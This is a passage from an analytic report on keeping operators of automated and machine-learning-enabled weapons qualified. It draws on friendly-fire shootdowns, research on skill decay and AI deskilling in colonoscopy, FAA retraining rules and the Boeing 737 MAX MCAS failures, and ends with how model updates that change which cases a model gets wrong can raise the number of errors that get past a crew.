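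The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames a lack of integrated training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. The group left home in September, presumably with the certification the Navy requires. By December, the cruiser had spent weeks away from the group and its equipment was failing, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that this triggered a new check. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its proficiency.

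Both cases weaken the claim that Navy practice is safer, but they do not show that it is less safe. Four shootdowns in 36 years are too few to rank the services, especially without data on how often each system tracked friendly aircraft. Aegis crews trusted the system too little in 1988 and too much in 2024, so a slogan such as "question the machine" cannot serve as a training standard. Crews need to know which sources of information are working at any given moment.

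Since the loss, the Navy has started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, according to TWZ. Officials said the IFF problem had affected ships across the fleet. Better training might have led the *Gettysburg*'s crew to doubt its display, but only engineers could fix the IFF problem.

### What carries over to learned systems

Patriot and Aegis rely largely on written rules, so after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, an instructor could teach crews which speeds and flight paths to treat with suspicion. Instructors for a system that uses a trained model have no such rules to draw on and must find the cases it handles poorly through testing.

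In action, the difference between written rules and machine learning matters less than it seems, because written rules are more useful to accident investigators than to a crew with a minute to prevent the accident. The Patriot crews did not foresee that radar interference could create a missile track, and faults in a system the Navy had used for decades surprised the *Gettysburg*'s crew.

The findings about crews should carry over almost unchanged to machine-learning-enabled weapons, because they concern how people share information under pressure. A drone team with a pilot, a sensor operator and a commander can misunderstand an order just as the Patriot battalion did. One member can know that a data link is failing and another that a label looks odd, without either telling the other. Evaluators should therefore test the people who will fight together, including the headquarters that gives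 the orders, and should make some equipment fail during the test without warning.

The lesson about friendly traffic carries over too, so some graded exercises should contain no valid target at all.

The Patriot experience is less useful for deciding how long a qualification should last, because developers may retrain a machine-learning model far more often than the Army upgraded Patriot's software.

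### Drone crews in 2026

The US military is quickly creating jobs and schools for drone operators, but it has published little about how crews qualify on weapons that use machine learning. In October 2026 the Army created the job of robotics technician, an expert who will advise commanders on how best to use autonomous systems (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). The Special Forces' training chief said that autonomy demands more than drone pilots and mechanics (Tucker, 2026, *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*). Such an adviser could fill a gap, since a commander often has nobody to ask about a model's known errors. But having one expert does not show that the whole crew can handle those errors.

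Other programmes focus on flying or on a particular aircraft. At the Pentagon's first "Top Drone" school in 2025, military and industry operators flew small first-person-view drones through a course that tested endurance and manoeuvrability (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon stages first ‘Top Drone’ school for operators to hone skills*). The Army has a Master Trainer Course for small drones, listed in the contents of an infantry journal on DVIDS. In October 2026 the Air Force certified a group to operate the Skydio X10D and teach others to use it before the drone reached its units (Stassis, 2026, *Air Force certifies group to operate, teach Skydio X10D*). The Air Force's Office of Special Investigations will use the drone for surveillance and to monitor crime scenes.

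Armed units could copy the good practice of certifying people on one model of drone and having instructors ready before it arrives. But certifying by drone model is too broad for learned software, because two identical aircraft can carry different versions of the recognition software.

Counter-drone crews have the most in common with Patriot crews, because both must identify threats in seconds when friendly aircraft may be in the same airspace. The US military has trained counter-drone crews at a joint school at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, which also houses the Army's air-defence school. No common public standard appears to require these crews to show that they can recognise and reject a false classification.

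Two new organisations could eventually set one. An Army memo of 1 October 2026 ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026). The day before, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to serve all the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that he also announced new frameworks for job specialties in each military department, to provide career paths for "autonomous warfighters".

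The Autonomous Warfare Command has no announced role in qualifying crews. According to the November memo that Vincent obtained, its approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by bringing the forces and industry together to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems. The mission statement does not mention training or certification, so the services and agencies remain responsible for certifying operators. If Congress does not pass the legislation that the command needs, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo. That might allow him to give the command a role in training.

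## Loss of manual and override skills

An operator who supervises a machine gets little practice at its job but has to take over when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. It applies equally to a drone pilot whose software finds the targets.

Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the result and handle the exceptions. Skills fade without use, so an expert who only monitors gradually loses expertise. Such an operator overcorrects and then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or the last correction. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most operator training, because they give operators the least practice.

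The loss of manual skills may not be apparent among the first operators of an automated system, because they learned to do the job manually before the automation arrived. Soldiers who have only identified vehicles with a model's help may never have learned the skill that a refresher course is meant to restore.

### What fades, and how fast

Three abilities can fade at different speeds:

- **Hand skills**, such as steering a drone by its camera picture.
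- **The thinking behind manual work**, such as identifying a vehicle, keeping track of the drone's position and planning the next step.
- **Readiness to override**, which means noticing a reason to stop or contradict the machine and acting on it in time.

Without practice, hand skills last longer than thinking skills or memory for procedures. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes a similar pattern in simulated spaceflight. Steering got only moderately worse in the first three months without practice, while memory for procedures was much worse after one month.

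Taking manual control depends partly on knowing what the system is currently doing, and that knowledge goes out of date within minutes. Bainbridge noted that plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly lacks this knowledge, even after a recent refresher course.

The best-known overall estimate of forgetting comes from a 1998 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) by Arthur and colleagues. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) reports that they found almost no loss within a day and a loss of about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. An average trainee who lost that much would perform like someone in the bottom tenth of newly trained people.

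That estimate is based on little evidence about long gaps in practice. About half the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year. A later meta-analysis of work-related training, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relationship between the loss and the length of the gap.

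Tatel pooled 457 studies of skills that involve movement. According to the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lose half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months without practice and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. But the time without practice explained only about 14% of the variation in lost accuracy, so a service should measure skill loss on its own tasks before it relies on the average.

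There is less evidence about the loss of readiness to override than about the loss of manual skill. In the life-support experiment by Bahner and colleagues, most students whose aid had worked perfectly in training missed its first silent failure. They had not had months to forget what they had learned, so a period of reliable performance by the aid seems to be enough to reduce readiness to override.

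### Airline pilots

Skills can also fade in people who do the job every week. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots mostly held their course, height and speed by hand, although only two said they ever practised with all the steering aids off.

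The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one of the 16 completed the exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also made instruments fail and switched off the system that normally reports such failures. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still followed it to the wrong height, even though other altimeters in the cockpit were working. A drone operator could similarly say that a label looks odd and carry on with the attack, so override training has to teach operators to act on a suspected error as well as notice it.

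Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

The study varied the level of automation experimentally, but the researchers had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they inferred the loss of skill rather than measuring it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This fits the idea that following the automation closely protects the skill, but a correlation among 16 pilots does not establish which causes which.

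### Doctors who search video with AI

The closest civilian parallel to target recognition may be colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches live video of the bowel for growths that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before they introduced it and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found growths in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

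Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI, and found no significant loss of skill once the AI was removed (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

| Share of patients in whom doctors found growths | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
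|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The two studies counted different kinds of growth, so only the changes within each row are comparable. Both are before-and-after comparisons without a control group of doctors who never used AI.

The Polish result has several possible explanations besides lost skill. The number of examinations nearly doubled because Poland suspended its screening programme, and the mix of patients changed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the colon. The detection rate with AI was no higher than the earlier rate without it, which suggests that something other than the doctors' unaided skill may have changed.

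The speed of the decline is another reason for doubt. The Polish doctors still worked without AI on some days, and three months is a short time to forget a skill one still uses. If AI did cause the decline, it probably reduced the doctors' effort rather than their ability. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors became less motivated and less focused, which more practice might do little to fix.

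The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive, because its margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline, but the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* notes that it took place at a single centre and that the team included developers of the AI.

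### Soldiers and fighter pilots

Military studies show that how quickly people lose skills depends heavily on the task and on what they do in the meantime. Gawron cites a test of 200 US soldiers whose scores fell by 18% to 26% in the six weeks after basic training.

Shields, Joyce and VanWert (1979), in *Chaparral Skill Retention*, found that air-defence soldiers did better when they could look things up. In a field experiment, the researchers trained 99 crew members of the Chaparral, a short-range missile system, to a perfect score on six tasks. They gave some groups a refresher after one or two months and tested everyone after four months. Average scores never fell below 80% of steps done correctly.

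All the soldiers had the technical manual in front of them for tasks such as switching on the launcher and setting up a field telephone. The researchers thought the soldiers would have needed much more frequent training without it. A manual is an easy remedy for forgotten steps in such tasks, but an operator cannot consult one while deciding whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

Normal duty may preserve more complex skills. Holt, Schreiber and colleagues (2011), in *Examining Operational Skill Decay*, trained 72 F-16 pilots in linked simulators for a week and retested them after three or six months of ordinary flying. Mission results did not decline significantly. The three-month group got worse at keeping a safe distance from enemy aircraft, but the six-month group improved, which forgetting would not explain. Holt and colleagues suspect that some skills faded and that their sample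 was too small to show it. The pilots had also kept flying by hand, so the result is weak evidence about a crew that leaves the work to a model.

### When a manual fallback is realistic

A person can take over only if the time left is longer than the time needed to notice the failure, understand the situation and act. If a munition is 300 metres from its target and flying at 50 metres per second, the operator has six seconds. ARI estimates that grasping a situation takes about three to seven seconds, so the operator may have time to abort the attack, but not to find another target and steer towards it.

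Bainbridge concluded that failures that unfold within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. A commander could apply the same rule by not using a weapon where its errors could kill civilians and nobody could stop it in time.

Manual control is sometimes worse than automatic control, even when there is time to use it. F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers because their corrections make a crash more likely, as Kahn (2025) explains in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. They still monitor the launch. Operators of machine-learning-enabled weapons also need to know which functions they should leave to the machine.

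| Situation | Is manual work realistic? | What to practise |
|---|---|---|
| The model mislabels vehicles, and the crew has minutes | Yes | Identifying vehicles without labels |
| Jamming blocks satellite navigation, but video and control links work | Yes | Flying by camera and finding the way by landmarks |
| Jamming cuts the control link | No | Setting before launch what the drone does if it loses the link |
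| An air-defence crew has a few aircraft to sort and several minutes | Yes, if it has been following the air picture | Identifying and engaging in manual mode |
| An air-defence crew has about a minute and one doubtful track | Only in part | Making one quick check, holding fire, asking a neighbouring unit |
| Many missiles arrive at once | No | Choosing modes and no-fire sectors beforehand, stopping the system |

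The studies of forgetting suggest which manual skills will fade first. Identifying targets is mostly mental work, so that skill probably fades sooner than steering. A drone pilot who has lost satellite navigation may still fly smoothly but lose track of where the aircraft is, like the airline pilots without their flight computer. Manual air defence is the most demanding of these tasks because the crew needs an up-to-date picture of the whole airspace as well as practice.

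Where crews can't realistically operate the weapon manually, they can still practise simpler actions. They should practise stopping the weapon until it becomes a reflex, using the real switch or an exact copy, because people learn fast, accurate reactions only on realistic equipment. The drill should begin with a reason to stop that trainees have to notice, because otherwise they learn only the movement.

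Holding fire is harder to practise because nothing visible happens. A crew that holds fire against a real missile may die, so commanders should decide in advance when a doubtful track justifies waiting. Handing over to another crew works only if that crew is already following the situation, so both crews need to rehearse a short message covering what has failed, what is in the air and who has permission to fire.

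### How often to practise

A simple forgetting curve shows how the interval between practices follows from the lowest performance a service will accept:

P(t) = B + (P₀ − B) × 0.5^(t/h)

Here B is the score of an untrained person, P₀ is the score just after training, t is the time since the last practice and h is the half-life, the time in which people lose half of what they gained. Setting P(t) equal to the lowest acceptable score, M, and solving for t gives the longest safe interval:

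t = h × log₂[(P₀ − B) / (M − B)]

Suppose untrained people identify 50% of vehicles correctly and trained people 90%. If the gain from training has a half-life of 6.5 months and the minimum acceptable accuracy is 80%, accuracy reaches that minimum after 6.5 × log₂(40/30), or about 2.7 months. The table also includes a hypothetical skill that fades faster.

| Lowest acceptable score | Interval with a half-life of 6.5 months | Interval with a half-life of 2 months |
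|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.3 months | 12 days |
| 80% | 2.7 months | 25 days |
| 75% | 4.4 months | 6 weeks |
| 70% | 6.5 months | 2 months |

Raising the minimum from 80% to 85% more than halves the interval. Yearly refreshers would be far too infrequent for any row of this table.

These intervals are probably too long. The curve describes the average operator, so about half the operators will have fallen below the minimum by the end of the interval. The curve's shape is also an assumption. Tatel found that a straight line with an early drop adequately described the pooled results for accuracy, and using that line would shorten the 2.7 months to less than two. A service should test its own crews after different gaps and choose an interval at which nearly all of them still pass.

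### Remedies and their costs

Scheduled manual practice is the most direct remedy. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator sessions where that is impossible. A drone crew could fly some training missions with the labels hidden, or name each vehicle before the label appears. This takes time, and the crew will miss some targets if it practices this way on real missions. An older review that Gawron cites found that people in refresher training usually regained their skill in fewer than half the original number of practice trials. It also found that the skill level people reached by the end of training best predicted how much they retained, so a longer first course can reduce the need for retraining later.

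Unannounced failures give operators practice in noticing when to override a system, which scheduled practice does not because they already know they are about to take over. But Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate because operators would stop trusting it, so deliberately introduced failures belong mainly in simulators.

Currency rules set the longest time a person may go without practice before losing a qualification. They work best when the limit differs by skill. Casner and colleagues report that US rules let pilots fly by sight without passengers after almost two years without flying, but let them fly on instruments only if the gap is no longer than six months. A weapon operator might similarly need to practise identification every month and basic flying twice a year.

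Currency rules are weak because counting hours or sessions is easier than measuring skill. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory reported that soldiers preparing to test a Patriot software upgrade in 2005 and 2006 completed their training events without meeting the performance goals. Gawron cites a 1967 comparison in which military pilots who flew only to stay proficient had more weaknesses than pilots with regular flying duties. A short test without the model would be a better requirement for staying qualified than a logbook entry, though it takes examiners' time and some operators will fail it when their unit needs them.

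Units also have to fit any required training around their other work. The US Army's *Maintaining Air Superiority* reports that units regularly arrive at an Army training centre in Germany with uncertified Stinger missile teams who have hardly handled the weapon. The article attributes this to home stations treating a skill that fades without practice as an additional duty.

Rotation moves operators between highly automated posts and posts where they do the work by hand. It gives them real practice instead of exercises, but it breaks up crews and reduces their experience on the automated system. *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System* (Orvis, Childress and Polich, 1992) found that scores on the military's aptitude test affected performance most consistently, followed by operator and unit experience. Operators would lose less of that experience through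 short exchanges within their unit than through a transfer every year or two, but such exchanges will become harder to arrange as models take over more of the manual posts.

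## Aviation's rules for retraining pilots, and the 737 MAX

Civil aviation has formal rules for deciding how much a qualified pilot must relearn when a manufacturer changes an aircraft. They are probably the closest model for updating weapon crews' training as software changes, but they have failed at least once. Boeing added an automatic flight-control function called MCAS to its 737 MAX airliner, made it more powerful late in development and left it out of the pilots' manual. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

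### Type ratings and the training board

In the United States, a pilot needs a type rating to captain a jet or any large aircraft. The rating is a permanent entry on the pilot's certificate, showing that they completed the training and passed the tests for that type. Separate rules on recent practice and regular checks determine whether the pilot may fly at a given time. One rating can cover several generations of aircraft. The 737 rating, for example, covers every version from the 1967 original to the MAX. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore has to decide what a pilot of one version must learn before flying another.

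A Flight Standardization Board of FAA staff makes that decision. The process has five main steps, according to the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2025):

1. The manufacturer lists the differences between the new aircraft and one that pilots already fly, and proposes a level of training for each.
2. The manufacturer and the board agree on the tests, the test pilots' experience and the meaning of each possible result before anyone flies.
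3. Test pilots fly the aircraft or a simulator, and the board decides whether they passed.
4. The board circulates a draft for comment and then publishes its report.
5. Each airline writes a course that meets at least the minimum in the report, and an FAA inspector approves it.

Tables list the differences, with one changed feature or manoeuvre per row. Each row shows whether the change alters how the aircraft flies and whether it alters a procedure, then gives one level for training and another for checking, from A (the lightest) to E. The highest level in any row becomes the minimum for moving from one version to the other. The examples below come from a draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Standardization Board Report* on the 737.

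| Level | Training | Usual check | Example of training at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reading a bulletin or manual revision | None at the time | A new version of the flight-management software |
| B | A lecture, video or computer lesson | Oral or written test | A system that warns of overrunning the runway |
| C | Practice on a device that reproduces one system | A check on such a device | A flight-management system added to the 737-200 |
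| D | Practice on a device that reproduces flight in real time | A check of the relevant manoeuvres | Flat-panel displays added to the 737-300 |
| E | Time in an advanced full simulator or the aircraft | Full proficiency check | The move from the previous 737 generation to the MAX, since 2020 |

The FAA reserves Level A for changes that would not affect safety even if a pilot never read the bulletin or forgot it. By that standard, a written notice would rarely be enough for a weapon update that changes which vehicles the model confuses.

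The board can use several tests to set the level. In the simplest, pilots who know only the old aircraft take a flight check in the new one, and a pass supports Level A or B. In another, pilots fly selected normal and emergency manoeuvres in both aircraft to compare handling, with no training for the new one. If they fail, the board assigns Level E, which normally means a separate type rating.

Another test measures whether pilots who take the manufacturer's proposed course can do the job. They complete the training, pass a check and then fly realistic routes with ordinary weather and air traffic control. The US directive on autonomous weapons does not explicitly require a test of this kind.

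### How one change moves through the process

In the simplest cases, the board can evaluate a change without a test flight, as it did for a new control unit on the 737. Pilots use the unit to enter routes and other data on the flight deck, and Boeing's new version has a touchscreen. In February 2025 the board compared the two versions and found them functionally equivalent. The FAA allows a decision by analysis when a change does not affect handling, makes no significant difference to procedures and needs no more than Level B training.

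The board settled on Level A training, including how to adjust the screen's brightness and clean it. The FAA then drafted a revision of its 737 report to add this training. Once the report is final, airlines can add the material to their courses for their inspectors to approve.

Bigger changes between aircraft require more training. Pilots who move from the 737s of the 1980s to a later generation with a different main display need at least 12 hours of interactive computer lessons, six hours in a flight training device and some supervised airline flying.

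The process depends on the manufacturer's list of differences being accurate. If the list omits or understates a change, the board may assign a level that fits the description but not the actual aircraft.

### How MCAS escaped the process

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation, and they sit in a different position. This made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. Boeing developed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. MCAS pushes the nose down without a pilot's command by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail.

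The fullest public account of the 737 MAX's development is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, so its judgements of Boeing and the regulator come from one party, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records and interviews with senior Boeing managers.

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid simulator training. Under a contract signed in December 2011, it had to cut the price of each MAX sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training for pilots of the previous generation of 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The project's chief engineer told the committee that Level B training was a "design objective".

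MCAS threatened that objective. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe it as an addition to an existing function called Speed Trim. They warned in their minutes that presenting it as new could bring "a greater certification and training impact". In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided what training to require, Boeing announced in a press release that pilots of the previous generation of 737 would not need a simulator course.

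On 30 March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabilizer at low speed. Boeing needed the change to meet the FAA's requirements for how an aircraft behaves near a stall. Within hours, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

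The training board tested the MAX in July and August 2016, after the redesign. But comparing how two aircraft handle would not reveal how MCAS responded to a false sensor reading unless the tests included that failure. In August the FAA provisionally approved Level B training and estimated that pilots could complete the computer course in about two hours, though Boeing had expected it to take up to 16.

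Boeing kept defending the decision. When colleagues asked in March 2017 about the prospect of simulator training, the chief technical pilot replied, "Boeing will not allow that to happen." He later talked at least one airline out of giving its pilots such training.

### The two crashes

MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. On 28 October 2018, a newly installed sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings during a flight to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat recognised what was happening and told the crew to flip two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. The plane landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

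The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next day as Lion Air flight 610, flown by two pilots who each had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots countered it amid several other alerts. The aircraft hit the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after a normal take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

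Boeing and the FAA had more than four months between the crashes to tell pilots what had gone wrong. Their first advisories, in November 2018, did not name MCAS. Boeing described it to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked about it. In January 2019 Boeing proposed Level A training on MCAS, which would have required pilots only to read about it. On 1 March, nine days before the second crash, the FAA warned that the change might not qualify for Level A.

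### What training could have changed

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that no single failure caused the crashes. It blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, Boeing's secrecy, and the FAA's poor oversight. The missing training therefore cannot fully explain the crashes. The last column of the table is an inference from the committee's evidence.

| Cause | Evidence | Could better training have helped? |
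|---|---|---|
| Reliance on one sensor | A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA questioned this in 2015 | Only by helping crews respond to the failure |
| Repeated activation | An engineer asked in 2016 whether this was a safety issue, and a colleague thought not | Only by helping crews respond to the failure |
| Wrong assumption about pilots | Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds; a Boeing test pilot took more than ten | Yes, but perhaps not enough to reach four seconds |
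| Missing warning | An alert for disagreement between the sensors did not work on more than 80% of the fleet | No |
| Faulty sensor and incomplete log | Lion Air's mechanic fitted the sensor the day before the crash, and the captain did not report using the switches | It might have produced a fuller log entry |
| Missing information | The pilots' manual did not describe MCAS | Yes |

The test pilot responded slowly in a simulator session in November 2012 and described the result as "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines about it, and Boeing said the rules did not require it to.

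The safe landing on 28 October is the best evidence that knowing which switches to use could have saved a crew. Someone on the flight deck knew, and the same aircraft reached Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. But that crew had a third pilot who could watch and think while the other two flew, and airline crews cannot count on having one.

Boeing's description of MCAS had been available to airlines for four months when the second crash occurred, which suggests that written information was not enough. The evidence is imperfect, because sending airlines a message does not guarantee that every pilot has absorbed it, but it still weighs against using Level A training for a failure that pilots must recognise within seconds.

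Simulator practice would probably have improved both crews' chances, but it would not have supplied the missing alert or stopped one bad sensor from triggering MCAS repeatedly. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the committee that pilots must be able to handle emergencies, but that designers should first avoid building traps for them. ARI makes much the same argument about machine-learning-enabled weapons.

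Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the regulations. The committee concluded from this that the regulations themselves needed repair.

### Simulator training and new law

Even after the two crashes, the board's draft report of April 2019 initially called for more instruction on MCAS but no extra simulator training (Insurance Journal, 2019). The board had evaluated new flight-control software the month before.

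It reversed this position after new evaluations in September 2020, which included regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union and airline pilots with varied experience. A separate advisory board examined whether ordinary airline pilots could reasonably manage failures of the redesigned MCAS, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*.

Since November 2020, pilots have had to complete special ground and simulator training before flying the MAX. The simulator part covers five tasks:

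- **MCAS working normally:** each pilot sees it activate near a stall and recovers.
- **A runaway stabilizer:** each pilot deals with a stabilizer that keeps moving by itself and then adjusts it by hand.
- **Manual adjustment in ordinary phases of flight:** each pilot sets the stabilizer by hand while approaching, breaking off a landing and levelling off.
- **A disagreement between flight computers:** the crew sees the monitor that detects it take effect and continues to a landing.
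- **A false angle-of-attack reading during take-off:** the crew experiences the resulting alerts and unreliable airspeed, and flies a missed approach with the fault still present.

Pilots must repeat the stabilizer and unreliable-airspeed exercises at least every 36 months. The FAA also added simulator training for pilots of the previous 737 generation, because those aircraft share much of the MAX's warning and stabilizer design.

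The current difference table still lists MCAS as a Level B change, and the simulator requirement comes from the special training programme. Judging changes row by row is a weakness because the MAX crews had to deal with a false reading, several alerts and a moving stabilizer at once. In its 2025 guidance, the FAA asks the board to consider the combined effect of all changes and to choose a comparison aircraft that shows how much the design has changed over its lifetime.

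Congress addressed the secrecy in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA did not add the relevant provisions to its guidance for training boards until September 2025. Under the guidance, manufacturers of large aircraft should tell the board about any system that can change the flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew, including how it works and how it can fail. For airliners with 30 or more seats, they should also explain how long they assume pilots will take to respond to a failure and what evidence supports the assumption. The guidance is not legally binding by itself, but the duty to disclose safety-critical information comes from statute.

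Before the MAX was grounded, the test pilots came mostly from US airlines and did not always represent everyone who would fly an aircraft, according to Flying's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*. For large airliners, they now include pilots with different levels of experience from US and foreign airlines.

### Where the comparison with weapons holds

Weapon makers can have the same incentive as Boeing to understate a change. A company that sells its updates as needing no new training will want to call a new model a minor revision. The buyer may want to believe it, because retraining takes crews away from operations, just as simulator courses take pilots away from paying flights. A contract that rewards the seller for avoiding training strengthens the incentive to understate changes.

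The closest parallel is the approval of the shortened manual, because the officials who let Boeing remove MCAS from it were judging a weaker version of the system than the one that went into service. An army might approve a drone course while the model only tracks a target that the operator has selected. If the developer later lets the model search for a lost target by itself, the course no longer matches the weapon. A decision about training should therefore specify the software version it covers. The FAA's board did this in 2020, when it evaluated the MAX training with one numbered version of the flight-control software.

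The new rule on response times would also work well for weapons. If a weapon's safety case relies on the operator to stop a mistaken attack, the maker could state how many seconds that takes and show results from ordinary crews, who may be slower than the company's own testers.

### Where it breaks down

MCAS had a stable function, and engineers could specify what activated it and what it did next, so an accurate row in a difference table would have shown the board what to examine. Retraining an image-recognition model can change its answers to thousands of images at once, and nobody has a list of those changes. A row that read "improved vehicle classification" could be true without giving an instructor any information about the new mistakes. Filling in the table would require testing the old and new versions on the same images.

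Aviation also has a regulator that is separate from the manufacturer and the airlines. That separation was imperfect, because the FAA let some Boeing employees act on its behalf, and the committee found that these employees had failed to pass on important concerns. But the FAA could ground the MAX and refuse to let it return without simulator training. For most machine-learning-enabled weapons, the American armed service that buys the weapon is probably also the only body that has to check the operators' training.

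The biggest difference between airliners and machine-learning-enabled weapons is how often they change. Boeing produced 12 derivatives of the 737 in the half-century to 2017, about one every four years, and the board revised its 737 report only six times between July 2017 and July 2024. Developers may retrain a weapon's model every few weeks. Analysis without test flights, as with the touchscreen, would be quick enough, but it works only when experts can tell from the design that a change will not matter to the crew. With a retrained model, they usually cannot know that until they have tested it.

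## Keeping crew certification current when the model changes

An update can make a model more accurate and still lead its crew to make more mistakes. Operators learn which cases a model gets wrong, and retraining changes which cases those are. After each update, a service has to decide whether its crews still know enough to operate the weapon, and how fast it can teach them the rest.

### How a better model can make a crew worse

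Suppose testers run the old and new versions of a model on the same 1,000 images. The old version gets 100 wrong and the new one only 60, but 30 of those 60 are images that the old version got right.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The 30 images that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong are negative flips. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which defined the term for image models, divides the number of negative flips by the total number of images. The negative flip rate here is 30/1,000, or 3%. Compatibility is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right, which here is 870/900, or about 97%.

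An update with 97% compatibility can still let more errors past the crew, depending on what the crew has learned. Suppose the crew had learned to catch 80% of the old version's 100 errors, so 20 got past. After the update, the crew still catches 80% of the 30 errors that both versions make, and misses 6. It also misses all 30 new errors, because they occur in cases where the crew had learned to trust the old version. In total, 36 errors now get past the crew, up from 20.

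| | Model's errors per 1,000 images | Errors that get past the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, trained crew | 100 | 20 |
| New version, no new training | 60 | 36 |
| New version, crew retrained to catch 80% again | 60 | 12 |

The update hurts the performance of the best crews most. In this example, a crew that caught more than 57% of the old version's errors would let more errors past after the update, while a crew that caught less than that would let fewer past, even without training. The 57% figure assumes, pessimistically, that the crew catches none of the new errors, but if it catches a fifth of them, the break-even point rises only to about 66%.

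The crew will also keep overruling the model in cases the update has fixed. If the crew rejects 80% of the 70 corrected labels out of habit, it discards 56 correct labels.

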